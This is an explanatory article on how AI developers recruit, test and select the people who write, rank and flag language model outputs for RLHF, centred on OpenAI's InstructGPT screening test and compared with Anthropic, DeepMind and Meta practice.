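# How AI developers screen and select the people who label harmful outputs and preferences

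## How human labels train a model, and why developers choose their labellers

AI developers pay people to write, compare and rate language model responses, and then train the models on their work. These people are called labellers, though some papers call them annotators, raters or crowdworkers. Many are contractors whom developers find through freelancing sites or through labelling vendors, which are companies that recruit and manage labellers. The best-known training method that uses their work is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which one model learns to predict which responses people prefer and a second model learns to write responses that the first one scores highly.

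The group of labellers can be small. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). To help choose them, OpenAI used a screening test, a set of tasks that candidates complete before being hired and that the developer scores.

RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Some of the labelling is now done by AI graders, which are models that rate responses in place of people. But Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and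 that its collection is among the most opaque parts of the process. OpenAI's 2022 account is therefore still unusually informative.

### One prompt, from ranking to training

A language model that has only been trained on web text continues whatever text it receives. Lambert shows such a model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about gambling law and plant breeding. A model with further training names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. In the InstructGPT recipe, the developer's first step towards that behaviour is to have labellers write good answers to prompts and train the model to imitate them.

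Labellers next compare responses. Ouyang and colleagues include screenshots of their labelling screen, which show a request to summarise a news article and several candidate summaries about parrots. The labeller rates each summary from 1 to 7, answers some yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranks the whole set from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each prompt came with four to nine responses, so each ranking contains between six and 36 pairs. These rankings are preference data, which are records of which of two or more responses to the same prompt a labeller judged better.

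From these pairs the developer trains a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, *r*. A simple rule connects the numbers with the labellers' choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The chance that a labeller prefers response A to response B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's, and the logistic function on the right turns that gap into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If one parrot summary scores 2 and another scores 1, the first has a 73% chance of being preferred; a gap of 3 would raise that to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the labeller's choice. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring summary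 and 1.31 if they chose the other one.

Only the differences between scores matter, so a developer could add ten to every score without changing anything. Ouyang and colleagues set zero, by convention, at the average score of the answers that labellers had written themselves. A high score means that labellers like these would probably pick the response over the alternatives. It does not guarantee that the response is true or safe, and Lambert points out that in some comparisons every response is wrong.

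The rule, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, is also an assumption about people. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Deciphered* that RLHF relies on the assumptions that a user's objective can be expressed as a function that gives each response a number, and that a neural network can approximate this function. When two groups of labellers want different things, a single number per response can capture little of that difference.

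Labellers are absent from the last step. Ouyang and colleagues took about 31,000 customer prompts, let the model respond, scored each response with the reward model, and adjusted the model so that high-scoring responses became more likely. They ran 256,000 rounds of this. From each score they subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that imitation had produced:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

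Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β, which they set at 0.02, controls how strongly drift from π₀ is penalised. The penalty matters because the reward model is least reliable on text unlike anything that labellers have compared. This step used no human labels. The reward model applied whatever it had learned from the contractors' rankings to responses, most of which none of the contractors had read.

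### Demonstrations, comparisons and harm flags

Labellers' jobs include writing example answers, called demonstrations, and ranking responses, which produces comparisons. InstructGPT's training set had demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and its reward model's training set had comparisons for about 33,000. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, training on demonstrations copies behaviour that people find desirable without accounting for what makes it desirable, while training on comparisons tries to recover the objective behind people's choices. Comparisons also have a practical advantage because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

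The yes-or-no questions on the labelling screen produce the third kind of label, harm flags. InstructGPT's labellers marked whether a response contained sexual or violent content, encouraged or failed to discourage violence or self-harm, denigrated a protected class, or gave harmful advice. Early in the project they also marked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but Ouyang and colleagues dropped that question because it took too much guesswork about how someone would use the text. For example, toxic sentences are harmful in a chatbot but useful to an engineer building a toxicity filter.

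InstructGPT's reward model was trained only on labellers' rankings, not on their flags. Ouyang and colleagues used the flags to compare finished models, but most of the harms were too rare in customer prompts to show a statistically significant difference. A labeller's sense of harm therefore reached the reward model only through the rankings, as one of many things that make one answer better than another. How much it counted depended on the instructions. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when they ranked answers for training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeller who followed the instructions could thus rank a useful but risky answer at the top for training and at the bottom in the final evaluations.

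### Why two careful labellers disagree about harm

Suppose a user asks for a joke to tell at an Irish grandmother's ninetieth birthday, and the model replies, "The doctor tested Nana's blood last week and found traces of it in the whiskey." One labeller marks the joke as denigrating a protected class because it relies on an association between the Irish and drink, a stereotype that a company's assistant should not be giving to strangers. A second labeller leaves the box empty because the user seems to be family, asked for a joke and got an affectionate one. Both labellers were careful, but the first was considering everyone who might come across the joke, while the second was considering the people at the party, and nothing in the prompt settles which audience counts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers could not see the context in which a response would be used.

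Written instructions can't settle every case. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, OpenAI told labellers to consider which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. That is a sensible way to choose between two explanations of a tax form, but for the birthday joke the answer depends on the labeller's own taste, and a labeller with an Irish grandmother may well choose differently from one without.

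*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preference data, unlike the answers in a mathematical dataset, are judgments that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and often under time pressure. How often these judgments diverge depends on the task. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audits Helpful and Harmless, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. For the audit, annotators sorted responses into harmful, unhelpful and acceptable. A second round of labels on 400 items agreed with the first at a Cohen's kappa of 0.50. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Annotators marked 162 responses harmful in one round and 170 in the other, so the totals alone would not have revealed the disagreement over which responses were harmful.

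Other projects found much less disagreement. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), a study of the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 models, annotators differed on 6% of their labels on average. That figure is not corrected for chance, and the categories were different, so the two results do not contradict each other. Some of the disagreements still concerned harm. In 45 cases for one model, annotators split over whether a refusal to answer was a plain refusal or a harmful one. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which sorted the reasons for disagreement in two preference datasets, also found that refusals on safety grounds often divide annotators, even when both responses refuse and differ only in manner. It found many disagreements over formatting and personal taste too, so the roughly 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers does not show how much they agreed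 about harm in particular.

### From summaries to sensitive prompts

Early RLHF work on language models dealt mostly with summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary, and a labeller in doubt could check the summary against the post. They also restricted the data to forums that the general public could understand.

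An earlier project had produced summaries that labellers rated highly but researchers thought poor, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the research team. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) applied the approach to whole books, again with trained labellers who wrote and compared summaries.

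It is reasonable to want labellers to agree with the researchers about whether a summary leaves out a post's main point, but researchers don't have the same authority on whether a joke insults Irish people.

InstructGPT brought questions of that second sort into the training data. Four in five of the prompts behind its reward model came from OpenAI's customers, who could ask for anything. Requests to generate text made up 45.6% of the customer prompts, and requests for summaries only 4.2%. Labellers tagged 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive. In its screening material, OpenAI used that label for anything that could elicit strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political text. The share was 0.9% among the demonstration prompts, most of which labellers had written themselves. Sensitive material was a small part of the work, but it was concentrated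 in the comparisons, from which the reward model learned what to score highly.

To limit costs, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, which made the choice of labeller matter more. If two labellers would have disagreed about a birthday joke, the data would contain only the verdict of whichever one happened to receive it, with no second label to show the disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues accept that a contractor's identity, beliefs, cultural background and personal history may affect judgments of this kind.

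They responded by selecting their labellers. They wanted to hire people who were "sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups" and good at identifying potentially harmful responses, and they designed the screening test to measure both.

Spotting harm and being sensitive to other groups are different abilities, and a person can have one without the other. Spotting harm depends largely on vigilance and knowledge, because the labeller has to notice the wrong dose in fluent medical advice or the slur that passes for slang. Sensitivity to other groups means predicting how people unlike oneself would take a response, including when they would not mind it. A labeller who flags every ethnic joke will catch the bad ones but may still be a poor guide to what Irish families find funny. Someone who grew up with Irish family toasts may judge a joke in one well but miss an insult to a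 group they have never met.

In their appendix on labeller selection, Ouyang and colleagues describe the purpose of screening as finding people with a high propensity to detect and respond to sensitive content, which is almost entirely the second aim. The first aim appears mainly in one criterion, which OpenAI assessed by relying on what candidates said about themselves.

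## The InstructGPT screening test, step by step

OpenAI drew its candidates from Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a labelling vendor. Ouyang and colleagues judged them on four criteria. Three depended on the researchers' own judgment of what a good answer was, and the other on what candidates said about themselves.

### Flagging, ranking and writing

The researchers put together a set of prompts and responses, some of them sensitive, and flagged the sensitive ones themselves. Candidates then flagged sensitive items in the same set, and the researchers measured how often each candidate's flags matched their own.

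"Sensitive" meant anything that could elicit strong negative feelings, which is not the same as "harmful". If a student asks for the main arguments on each side of the abortion debate and the model summarizes them fairly, a candidate should probably flag the answer because the topic is political and upsets people, though few would want the model to answer differently. If the model tells a parent in a calm, friendly tone to give a toddler an adult dose of paracetamol, the advice is dangerous, but a candidate could reasonably leave it unflagged because nothing about the text is upsetting to read. The flagging exercise was therefore a better check on whether candidates noticed touchy subjects and offensive language than on whether they would catch bad advice.

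For the ranking exercise, OpenAI took prompts submitted by customers, generated several responses to each, and asked candidates to rank them by overall quality. The researchers ranked the same responses and measured how closely the candidates' rankings matched their own. This exercise was the closest to what labellers would later do for the reward model, but it was not specifically about harm, so a candidate could lose marks for preferring a longer product description than the researchers did.

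In the writing exercise, candidates responded to a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers rated each response from 1 to 7, and the average became the candidate's "demonstration score". For example, a woman might ask for help texting her father that she won't bring the children for Christmas because of his drinking. A candidate who refused to help or wrote a lecture on alcoholism would presumably score badly. A good message would say plainly why the children aren't coming and suggest another way for him to see them.

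The writing exercise was the only one in which candidates had to respond to a sensitive request themselves, but those who were hired rarely had to do so. About 115 of the 12,725 prompts in the demonstration training set were sensitive, if the 0.9% share that labellers recorded holds for the whole set.

### The question about cultural groups

OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively identify sensitive content in a broad range of areas. Ouyang and colleagues state that, for legal reasons, they could not hire contractors based on demographic criteria, so they instead asked each candidate, "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?"

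The question is about knowledge and confidence, so candidates could name groups to which they did not belong. A Swede who had spent ten years in Lagos could name Nigerians, and a nurse could name disabled people. Ouyang and colleagues describe no check on the answers, such as extra flagging items about the groups a candidate named. A confident candidate might therefore list more groups than a modest one who knew more about each of them.

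This criterion also differs from the others because the value of a candidate's answer depends on who else is on the team. For example, the tenth candidate to name American politics adds little, even if they know the subject well.

### From scores to a hiring decision

The researchers looked for people who did well on all four criteria, using an anonymised version of the data to make their selections. They set soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on both flagging and rankings, and a demonstration score of 6 out of 7. They gave no cut-off for the question about cultural groups. Because that criterion was subjective, they made the final choice subjectively.

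The two candidates below and the lengths of the exercises are invented. Each candidate flags 40 items, ranks four responses to each of ten prompts (which gives 60 pairs), and answers five sensitive prompts.

| Criterion | Soft cut-off | Rosa | Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that match the researchers' | 75% | 36 of 40 (90%) | 31 of 40 (78%) |
| Ranked pairs that match the researchers' | 75% | 51 of 60 (85%) | 44 of 60 (73%) |
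| Average demonstration score | 6 out of 7 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Topics and groups named | None | Women, Catholics, Philippine politics | Bengali Muslims, caste, migrant workers in the Gulf |

Rosa is an easy choice. Daniel is one pair short on rankings, so a strict cut-off would exclude him. With a soft cut-off, the researchers could accept him because nobody else had named those groups, or reject him because ranking is most of the job. Either decision would fit the procedure Ouyang and colleagues describe, so the full set of scores would not be enough to determine whom OpenAI hired.

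One of Daniel's nine mismatches might be a matrimonial advert that asks for a "fair" bride. He flagged it because he read "fair" as a demand for light skin, while the researchers saw nothing wrong with it. The mismatch lowers his score, although he may have noticed something they missed. Anonymising the data would keep his name out of the decision, but his list of groups would still give the researchers some idea of where he comes from.

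A 75% cut-off for rankings was fairly demanding, because the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' earlier summarisation project had agreed with one another only 73% of the time. OpenAI may have chosen test items its researchers felt sure about, but Ouyang and colleagues do not say so. They also do not report how many people took the test, how many passed, or how much the question about cultural groups counted. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and choose data for their models, found no further information of this kind for GPT-4 and OpenAI's follow-up work.

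### Who the labellers were

Ouyang and colleagues kept the team to about 40 people so they could communicate closely with contractors who worked full-time on the task. They later sent the labellers a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 responded.

Fourteen of the 19 respondents were under 35, and none were 65 or older. Seventeen had a university degree, including seven with a master's, but none had a doctorate. Half were men, 44% were women, and 6% chose "nonbinary / other".

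By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe accounted for about 5% each, or one person per country. By ethnicity, 53% identified as Southeast Asian, 32% as white, 16% as Latinx, 11% as Black and 5% as East Asian. The total exceeds 100%, so some people evidently chose more than one ethnicity. Nobody identified as Middle Eastern, or as Indigenous, Native American or Alaskan Native.

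The published results list no South Asian ethnicity, so some respondents from Bangladesh and India probably chose "Southeast Asian" as the nearest label. *Decoding Alignment* gives the 53% as the share of labellers based in Southeast Asia, but the question was about ethnicity, and the published results do not include where people lived. These distinctions matter because OpenAI chose the team partly for its sensitivity to different groups. Someone from Dhaka has no special insight into what insults people in Manila, and a Filipino who grew up in Chicago may judge a joke differently from one who has never left the Philippines.

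Fewer than half of the team replied, so the survey is only a rough guide. The four or so Bangladeshi respondents might have been the only Bangladeshis on the team or a small share of them. Some labellers who did not reply may have been Middle Eastern, but if none were, people from other backgrounds judged every joke about Arabs in the data.

### Labellers who took no test

OpenAI also hired a separate set of labellers from the same vendors, gave them no screening test and used none of their work for training. Ouyang and colleagues included these "held-out" labellers to find out whether InstructGPT would also suit people who had not helped train it. These labellers are also the closest thing to a control group for the screening test.

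The held-out labellers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time (±1.3 percentage points), compared with 72.6% (±1.5) for the screened labellers. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost five points. The gap is also in the opposite direction from what one would expect if screening produced a more consistent team.

However, OpenAI had selected labellers for agreement with its researchers, not with each other. Two labellers who consider every ethnic joke harmless will agree with each other about those jokes, but both will do badly on the flagging exercise. The question about cultural groups may even have reduced agreement between labellers by bringing in people with different knowledge. A better check would be how often each group of labellers matched the researchers on real work, but Ouyang and colleagues do not report that.

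Real differences in judgment probably explain more of the disagreement among screened labellers than confusion about the task does. All 19 survey respondents agreed or strongly agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, though people can misunderstand instructions without noticing.

In the second comparison, the held-out labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the labellers whose work had trained InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that InstructGPT was not simply overfitting to the particular tastes of its own labellers.

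That conclusion is reasonable, but GPT-3 was a weak baseline. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. One example that Ouyang and colleagues picked out shows why. Someone asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog. A labeller could choose between those responses without any sensitivity to other cultures.

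Harmful responses to customer prompts were also too rare for the two groups to disagree about them often. Similar overall preferences are therefore weak evidence that screened and unscreened labellers would judge a cruel joke the same way. OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), says more work is needed on inputs where people disagree about what the model should do.

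### Predicting labellers whom the reward model had not seen

Ouyang and colleagues also tested how much the reward model depended on particular labellers. They divided the labellers into five groups that had each produced roughly the same amount of comparison data. They trained a reward model on data from four of the groups and tested its predictions on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. They repeated the training with three random seeds (different random starting points) to check that the results did not depend on luck.

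The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by labellers in the group left out. Guessing would be right half the time, so the models' advantage over guessing was only about an eighth smaller for unfamiliar labellers. The 72.4% is also close to the 72.6% rate at which the screened labellers agreed with each other, so a reward model predicted a familiar labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice would have.

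These averages reveal little about sensitive content, however, because there was so little of it. Suppose that, when the labellers were unfamiliar, the reward models did no better than guessing on the 6.9% of prompts that were sensitive, and lost nothing on the rest. Their overall accuracy would fall by only about 1.5 percentage points:

$$0.069 \times (72.4 - 50) \approx 1.5$$

The actual fall in accuracy was 2.8 points. That is consistent with the model failing completely to predict unfamiliar labellers' preferences on sensitive prompts, and also with it not failing on them at all. OpenAI would have needed to report accuracy on sensitive prompts separately to distinguish between these possibilities.

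The experiment could not measure the effect of screening either, because all five groups came from the training labellers. The reward model was trained and tested on different labellers' choices, but all of them had passed the same screening test.

### Why this was not a randomised test of screening

A randomised trial would give every candidate in one pool the screening test. OpenAI would then form one team from those who passed and another by drawing names at random from the whole pool. Both teams would receive the same training and instructions and work on the same prompts. OpenAI would train a model on each team's labels and have a third group, chosen in advance, compare the two models on sensitive requests.

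OpenAI did not assign InstructGPT's labellers to the training and held-out groups at random, and because the held-out labellers never took the screening test, nobody knows how many would have passed. If most would have, the two groups were much alike from the start. They may also have differed in ways unrelated to screening. The training labellers went through an onboarding process, asked questions in a shared chat room and received feedback while the instructions changed. Ouyang and colleagues do not say how much of this support the held-out labellers received, or whether the two agreement figures come from the same comparisons. If the held-out labellers compared responses that differed more in quality, they would have found it easier to agree.

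The biggest gap is that nobody trained a model on the unscreened labellers' judgments. The published results show that people who had not taken the test also liked the model that screened labellers had helped to train, but they don't show whether a team without screening would have produced a worse, equally good or better model.

### What labellers did after passing

Even if the test found the right people, two decisions limited how much they could use the abilities for which OpenAI had chosen them.

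OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when ranking responses for training. A labeller who saw at once what was wrong with a cruel response might therefore still have to rank it first, because it gave the customer what he wanted.

Ouyang and colleagues did not put harmlessness first because the model would then have had to refuse some requests, and they worried that it would learn to refuse innocent ones as well. They also thought that risk varies by application, so developers would probably want to configure what a model refuses. They left these decisions to future work and allowed the model to produce harmful or dishonest responses when users asked for them.

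The results are consistent with those instructions. In one evaluation, the researchers had models complete sentences and used an automatic detector to score the completions for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. When prompted to be respectful, the largest InstructGPT model averaged 0.20 and GPT-3 averaged 0.23. When prompted to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3, averaging 0.40 compared with 0.29. A model of the same size trained only on demonstrations averaged 0.26 on the offensive prompts, so the increase seems to come from the later training, which used rankings by labellers who were good at recognising offensive text.

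OpenAI also dropped the "potentially harmful" label, which it considered too speculative. One of the screening test's two aims had been to find people who were good at identifying potentially harmful responses, but OpenAI now asked labelers only the narrower yes-or-no questions.

The narrower questions are easier to answer consistently, but some harms don't clearly fit any of them. For example, a polite message that helps a man persuade his elderly aunt to change her will contains no violence, sex or slurs. A labeller might have marked it as potentially harmful on the earlier form, but on the later one would have to decide whether it was harmful advice or inappropriate for an assistant, and might tick neither.

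### Whose preferences the model learned

Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues describe whose preferences influenced InstructGPT. They begin with the labellers, but stress that these people were paid for their judgments and followed OpenAI's instructions. The researchers' own preferences also mattered, because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. The screening test gave them further influence, which they do not list, because they used it to hire people whose flags and rankings resembled the researchers' own.

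Customers influenced the model through the prompts they submitted, but their interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. The customers also weren't representative of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which biased the group towards the employees' networks.

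Ouyang and colleagues present InstructGPT as a demonstration that a model can be aligned to a specific group of people for a specific application. They do not claim that any of the groups involved is the right source of preferences. In their view, no one can train a system that suits everyone's preferences at once or makes compromises everyone would accept. As one option, they suggest building models that can adopt the preferences of particular groups, so that communities with different values could use different models. They add that such models could still affect people outside the group, and that someone would have to decide which groups to include.

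The InstructGPT paper also questions whether a model should follow the average labeller. It suggests that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to labellers from that group. OpenAI goes further in its announcement, saying that the group's preferences should carry more weight. The InstructGPT data were poorly suited to this because most comparisons had only one labeller and the survey of labellers' backgrounds was anonymous. If a text contained a joke about Zimbabweans, OpenAI could not tell from the survey whether the team's Zimbabwean labeller had judged it.

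## How other developers and their vendors recruit and test labellers

OpenAI was testing labellers two years before InstructGPT, and by 2023 Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta had each published some account of how they chose theirs. The companies looked for different qualities. OpenAI's summarisation team wanted people who made the same choices as its researchers. Anthropic wanted people who wrote well and held interesting conversations (Bai, Jones and colleagues, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). DeepMind mainly wanted people who had understood the task, judging by *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), its paper on the chatbot Sparrow. Meta tested candidates' English, writing and agreement with its staff, and an appendix to *Llama 2* (2023) gives the pass marks.

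All four procedures are more than three years old, so the table describes history and not necessarily current practice.

| Project | Source of workers | Test | Pass mark | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries (2020) | Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge | Paid practice on a shared set of comparisons | A minimum speed and rate of agreement with researchers | Shared questions in 10–20% of the work; dismissal of the weakest |
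| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Amazon Mechanical Turk (US only) and Upwork | No formal test; staff read workers' conversations | None | Bans for very poor work; a retrospective measure of agreement |
| DeepMind's Sparrow (2022) | A crowdsourcing platform; UK graduates with English as a first language | Tutorials and comprehension checks | 75% of the comprehension checks | Surveys of well-being |
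| Meta's Llama 2 (2023) | Annotation platforms | Four tests, one partly on sensitive topics | From 80% to 90% on scored questions; about 4 out of 5 for writing | Review of written answers by content managers |

### Matching the researchers

OpenAI's summarisation team compared many pairs of summaries itself before hiring large numbers of labellers. It also had a few labellers compare pairs, and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for everyone else.

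OpenAI started new labellers on a paid exercise that both trained and screened them. After judging some pairs of summaries, they immediately saw which one the researchers had chosen and why. Labellers who at first favoured elegant writing could learn from this that the researchers valued accuracy far more than style. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, but it did not publish either threshold.

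The checks continued after hiring. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a pool that other labellers also answered, and the team used the results to show people where they disagreed. It also held office hours and occasional video calls about hard cases, and it fired the lowest performers. The reward model did not improve when the team left out data from workers who agreed less often, which makes all this effort harder to justify.

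Meta gave candidates four tests. The first took 50 minutes and had three sections, covering grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates needed 90% on the first section before they could attempt the other two. The second test had 42 questions on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, plus two writing exercises. Candidates had to agree with Meta on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for the writing. In the third, they graded and ranked responses in 31 questions and had to match the preferences of Meta's staff on more than 26 (at least 87%). In the fourth, they wrote responses to at least six of 18 prompts, and Meta's staff read every response.

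The second test is the closest of these to the flagging exercise that OpenAI gave InstructGPT candidates, but someone could pass it with a poor grasp of what Meta considered sensitive. *Llama 2* gives a single pass mark of 80% for the questions and does not say how many concerned sensitive topics. If 20 did and another 20 were about ranking, a candidate who ranked everything as Meta wanted could get eight of the sensitive questions wrong, or 40% of them, and still reach 80%.

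The order of the tests also affects who is selected. A woman in Manila who knows which words insult domestic workers might never see the sensitive questions, because her 85% on the first section of the English test was too low to continue.

It is unclear which labellers took these tests. *Decoding Alignment* links the tests to the people who wrote example answers and treats it as unknown whether the people who compared responses also took them. The appendix refers to annotators for Meta's "different data collection tasks", which suggests that both groups did. This matters because Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. They came in 14 weekly batches, the first with about 5,600 and the last with about 249,000, and Meta kept adding annotators during that time. *Decoding Alignment* found no information on how many annotators there were or on their backgrounds.

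Meta also told its writers to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness when a prompt could lead to a problematic response, a different priority from the one OpenAI gave InstructGPT's labellers. Content managers then approved, edited or rejected what the writers produced.

### Choosing people who write well

Anthropic selected workers by spot-checking their writing rather than their labels, partly because writing was easier to check. Bai and colleagues also guessed that people who wrote well and drew the model into more interesting discussions would be better judges of which response was helpful or harmless.

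Anthropic began on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, and invited only US workers with "master" status, which Amazon awards for a strong record on the site. It had tried a wider, international group and found the data considerably worse, though it acknowledges that it based this on spot-checks, not a systematic study. About 20 workers produced some 80% of the data. Anthropic's staff read those workers' conversations, mainly for sophistication and variety, and listed the people they wanted to keep working with. They vetted freelancers on Upwork in a similarly light way.

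The method suited the job better than it may seem to, because Anthropic's workers wrote their own prompts, whereas InstructGPT's labellers mostly judged responses to customers' prompts. Unimaginative writers would have produced repetitive prompts. In the harmlessness task, workers tried to provoke the model into doing something bad, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and then picked the more harmful of two responses. They made this choice on harm alone, so their sense of harm affected the data much more directly than it could have through InstructGPT's rankings of overall quality.

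Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd, but 20 people is a small group. If they produced 80% of the data, each contributed 4% on average, and a blind spot shared by five of them would have affected a fifth of the dataset. They probably shared a few blind spots, since Anthropic's labellers all lived in the United States and 68% were white, according to *Decoding Alignment*.

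The workers' choices matched the researchers' on only around 63% of about 320 comparisons. Bai and colleagues suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though it was trained on the workers' comparisons. This can happen because individual workers make careless choices, and a model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons can learn the general tendency without copying every mistake. The data can therefore be useful even when workers and researchers often disagree.

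Some of the workers' mistakes came from a lack of diligence rather than from their taste. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. Reading the workers' conversations would not have shown Anthropic who clicked on links.

### Understanding the rules

DeepMind gave its raters less discretion. Its researchers wrote individual rules for Sparrow, including ones against threats, stereotypes, medical advice and pretending to have a body. In one task, a rater saw a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation, and recorded whether it had.

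DeepMind gave raters five to ten practice tasks and showed them the right answer and an explanation after each one. It also wrote check questions whose answers should be clear to anyone who had understood the task, and used data only from raters who got at least 75% of them right.

That figure looks the same as InstructGPT's cut-off but measures something else. OpenAI's candidates had to match the researchers on material about which reasonable people differ, while DeepMind chose questions that it thought had obvious answers. DeepMind had a rule against microaggressions, which it defined as statements that subtly communicate bias against historically marginalised groups. If Sparrow told a user from Lagos that her English was impressively good, a rater who had passed every check question could still take the remark as a compliment. Raters often disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken this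 rule. DeepMind thought better instructions or training might help. Perhaps no instructions would have resolved the disagreement, and a group of raters who were 81% white may have judged such remarks differently from another group.

Sparrow's raters agreed with each other 67% of the time on the simpler question of which of three responses was best, where guessing would give about 33%. This is stronger agreement than the 63% Anthropic found on a choice between two responses, although Anthropic was comparing workers with researchers.

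DeepMind also monitored how the work affected raters. An ethics committee reviewed the pay and study design, and company policy required paying raters at least a living wage for where they lived. Raters could skip upsetting tasks without penalty. After trying to make Sparrow break a harm rule, they answered a survey, and in 12 of 533 surveys (2.3%) they reported that the task had affected their well-being more than similar work without harmful language. They reported the same in 13 of 209 surveys (6.2%) after reading and rating other people's conversations. In an earlier study of toxicity labelling, 62.3% of raters reported that the work had a larger negative effect on them than other labelling.

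The researchers were surprised by the difference and cautioned that the studies were not directly comparable. They suspected that mixing harmful and harmless material and letting raters skip conversations had helped, but they did not test this. Skipping is humane, but it can also change who decides what is harmful. Two raters mentioned skipping a conversation because its sexual content made them uncomfortable. If many did the same, the raters who minded such content least would decide when Sparrow had been sexually aggressive.

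### What developers disclose now

*Decoding Alignment*, a survey of six families of models from five companies, found nothing in later documents as detailed as Meta's appendix. One of its ten questions is how each developer hires, selects and prepares labellers, and its answers for OpenAI cover nothing after InstructGPT.

For Claude 3, Anthropic stated that it works with several "data work platforms" whose workers choose between responses, evaluate them against various criteria and look for safety vulnerabilities. Anthropic included a similar statement with Claude 4 in May 2025. Both statements indicate that vendors recruit the workers, but neither specifies what the vendors test for.

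When describing its first Gemini models, Google said it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not say whether these include preference data. Meta has disclosed nothing about how it chose annotators for Llama 3 or Llama 4. *Decoding Alignment* also found nothing about the labellers for Google's Gemma models or Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba did publish the criteria its labellers apply, which for Qwen 2.5 included truthfulness, conciseness and "debiasing".

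*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, cites the survey for the claim that major developers almost entirely stopped reporting labellers' backgrounds and training after 2022. That date is about right for backgrounds but slightly too early for tests, since Meta published its pass marks in July 2023. The paper compares building a preference dataset to conducting a survey, where a narrow or opaque choice of respondents can bias the results.

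The most recent model in *Decoding Alignment* is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the survey's findings do not extend to the models of 2026. One innocent explanation for the shorter accounts is that developers now have less human labour to describe. Meta wrote that models had generated most of Llama 3's training data. But human labelling has not disappeared. According to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), projects for OpenAI can include more than 10,000 contractors, compared with about 40 for InstructGPT.

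Some research datasets are documented in much more detail. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that a labelling vendor hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for the paper's dataset, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country. The researchers asked them to judge by their own opinions and not by an external rubric, so a labeller who disagreed with the researchers about a response would not have made a mistake.

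### Applying to a labelling vendor

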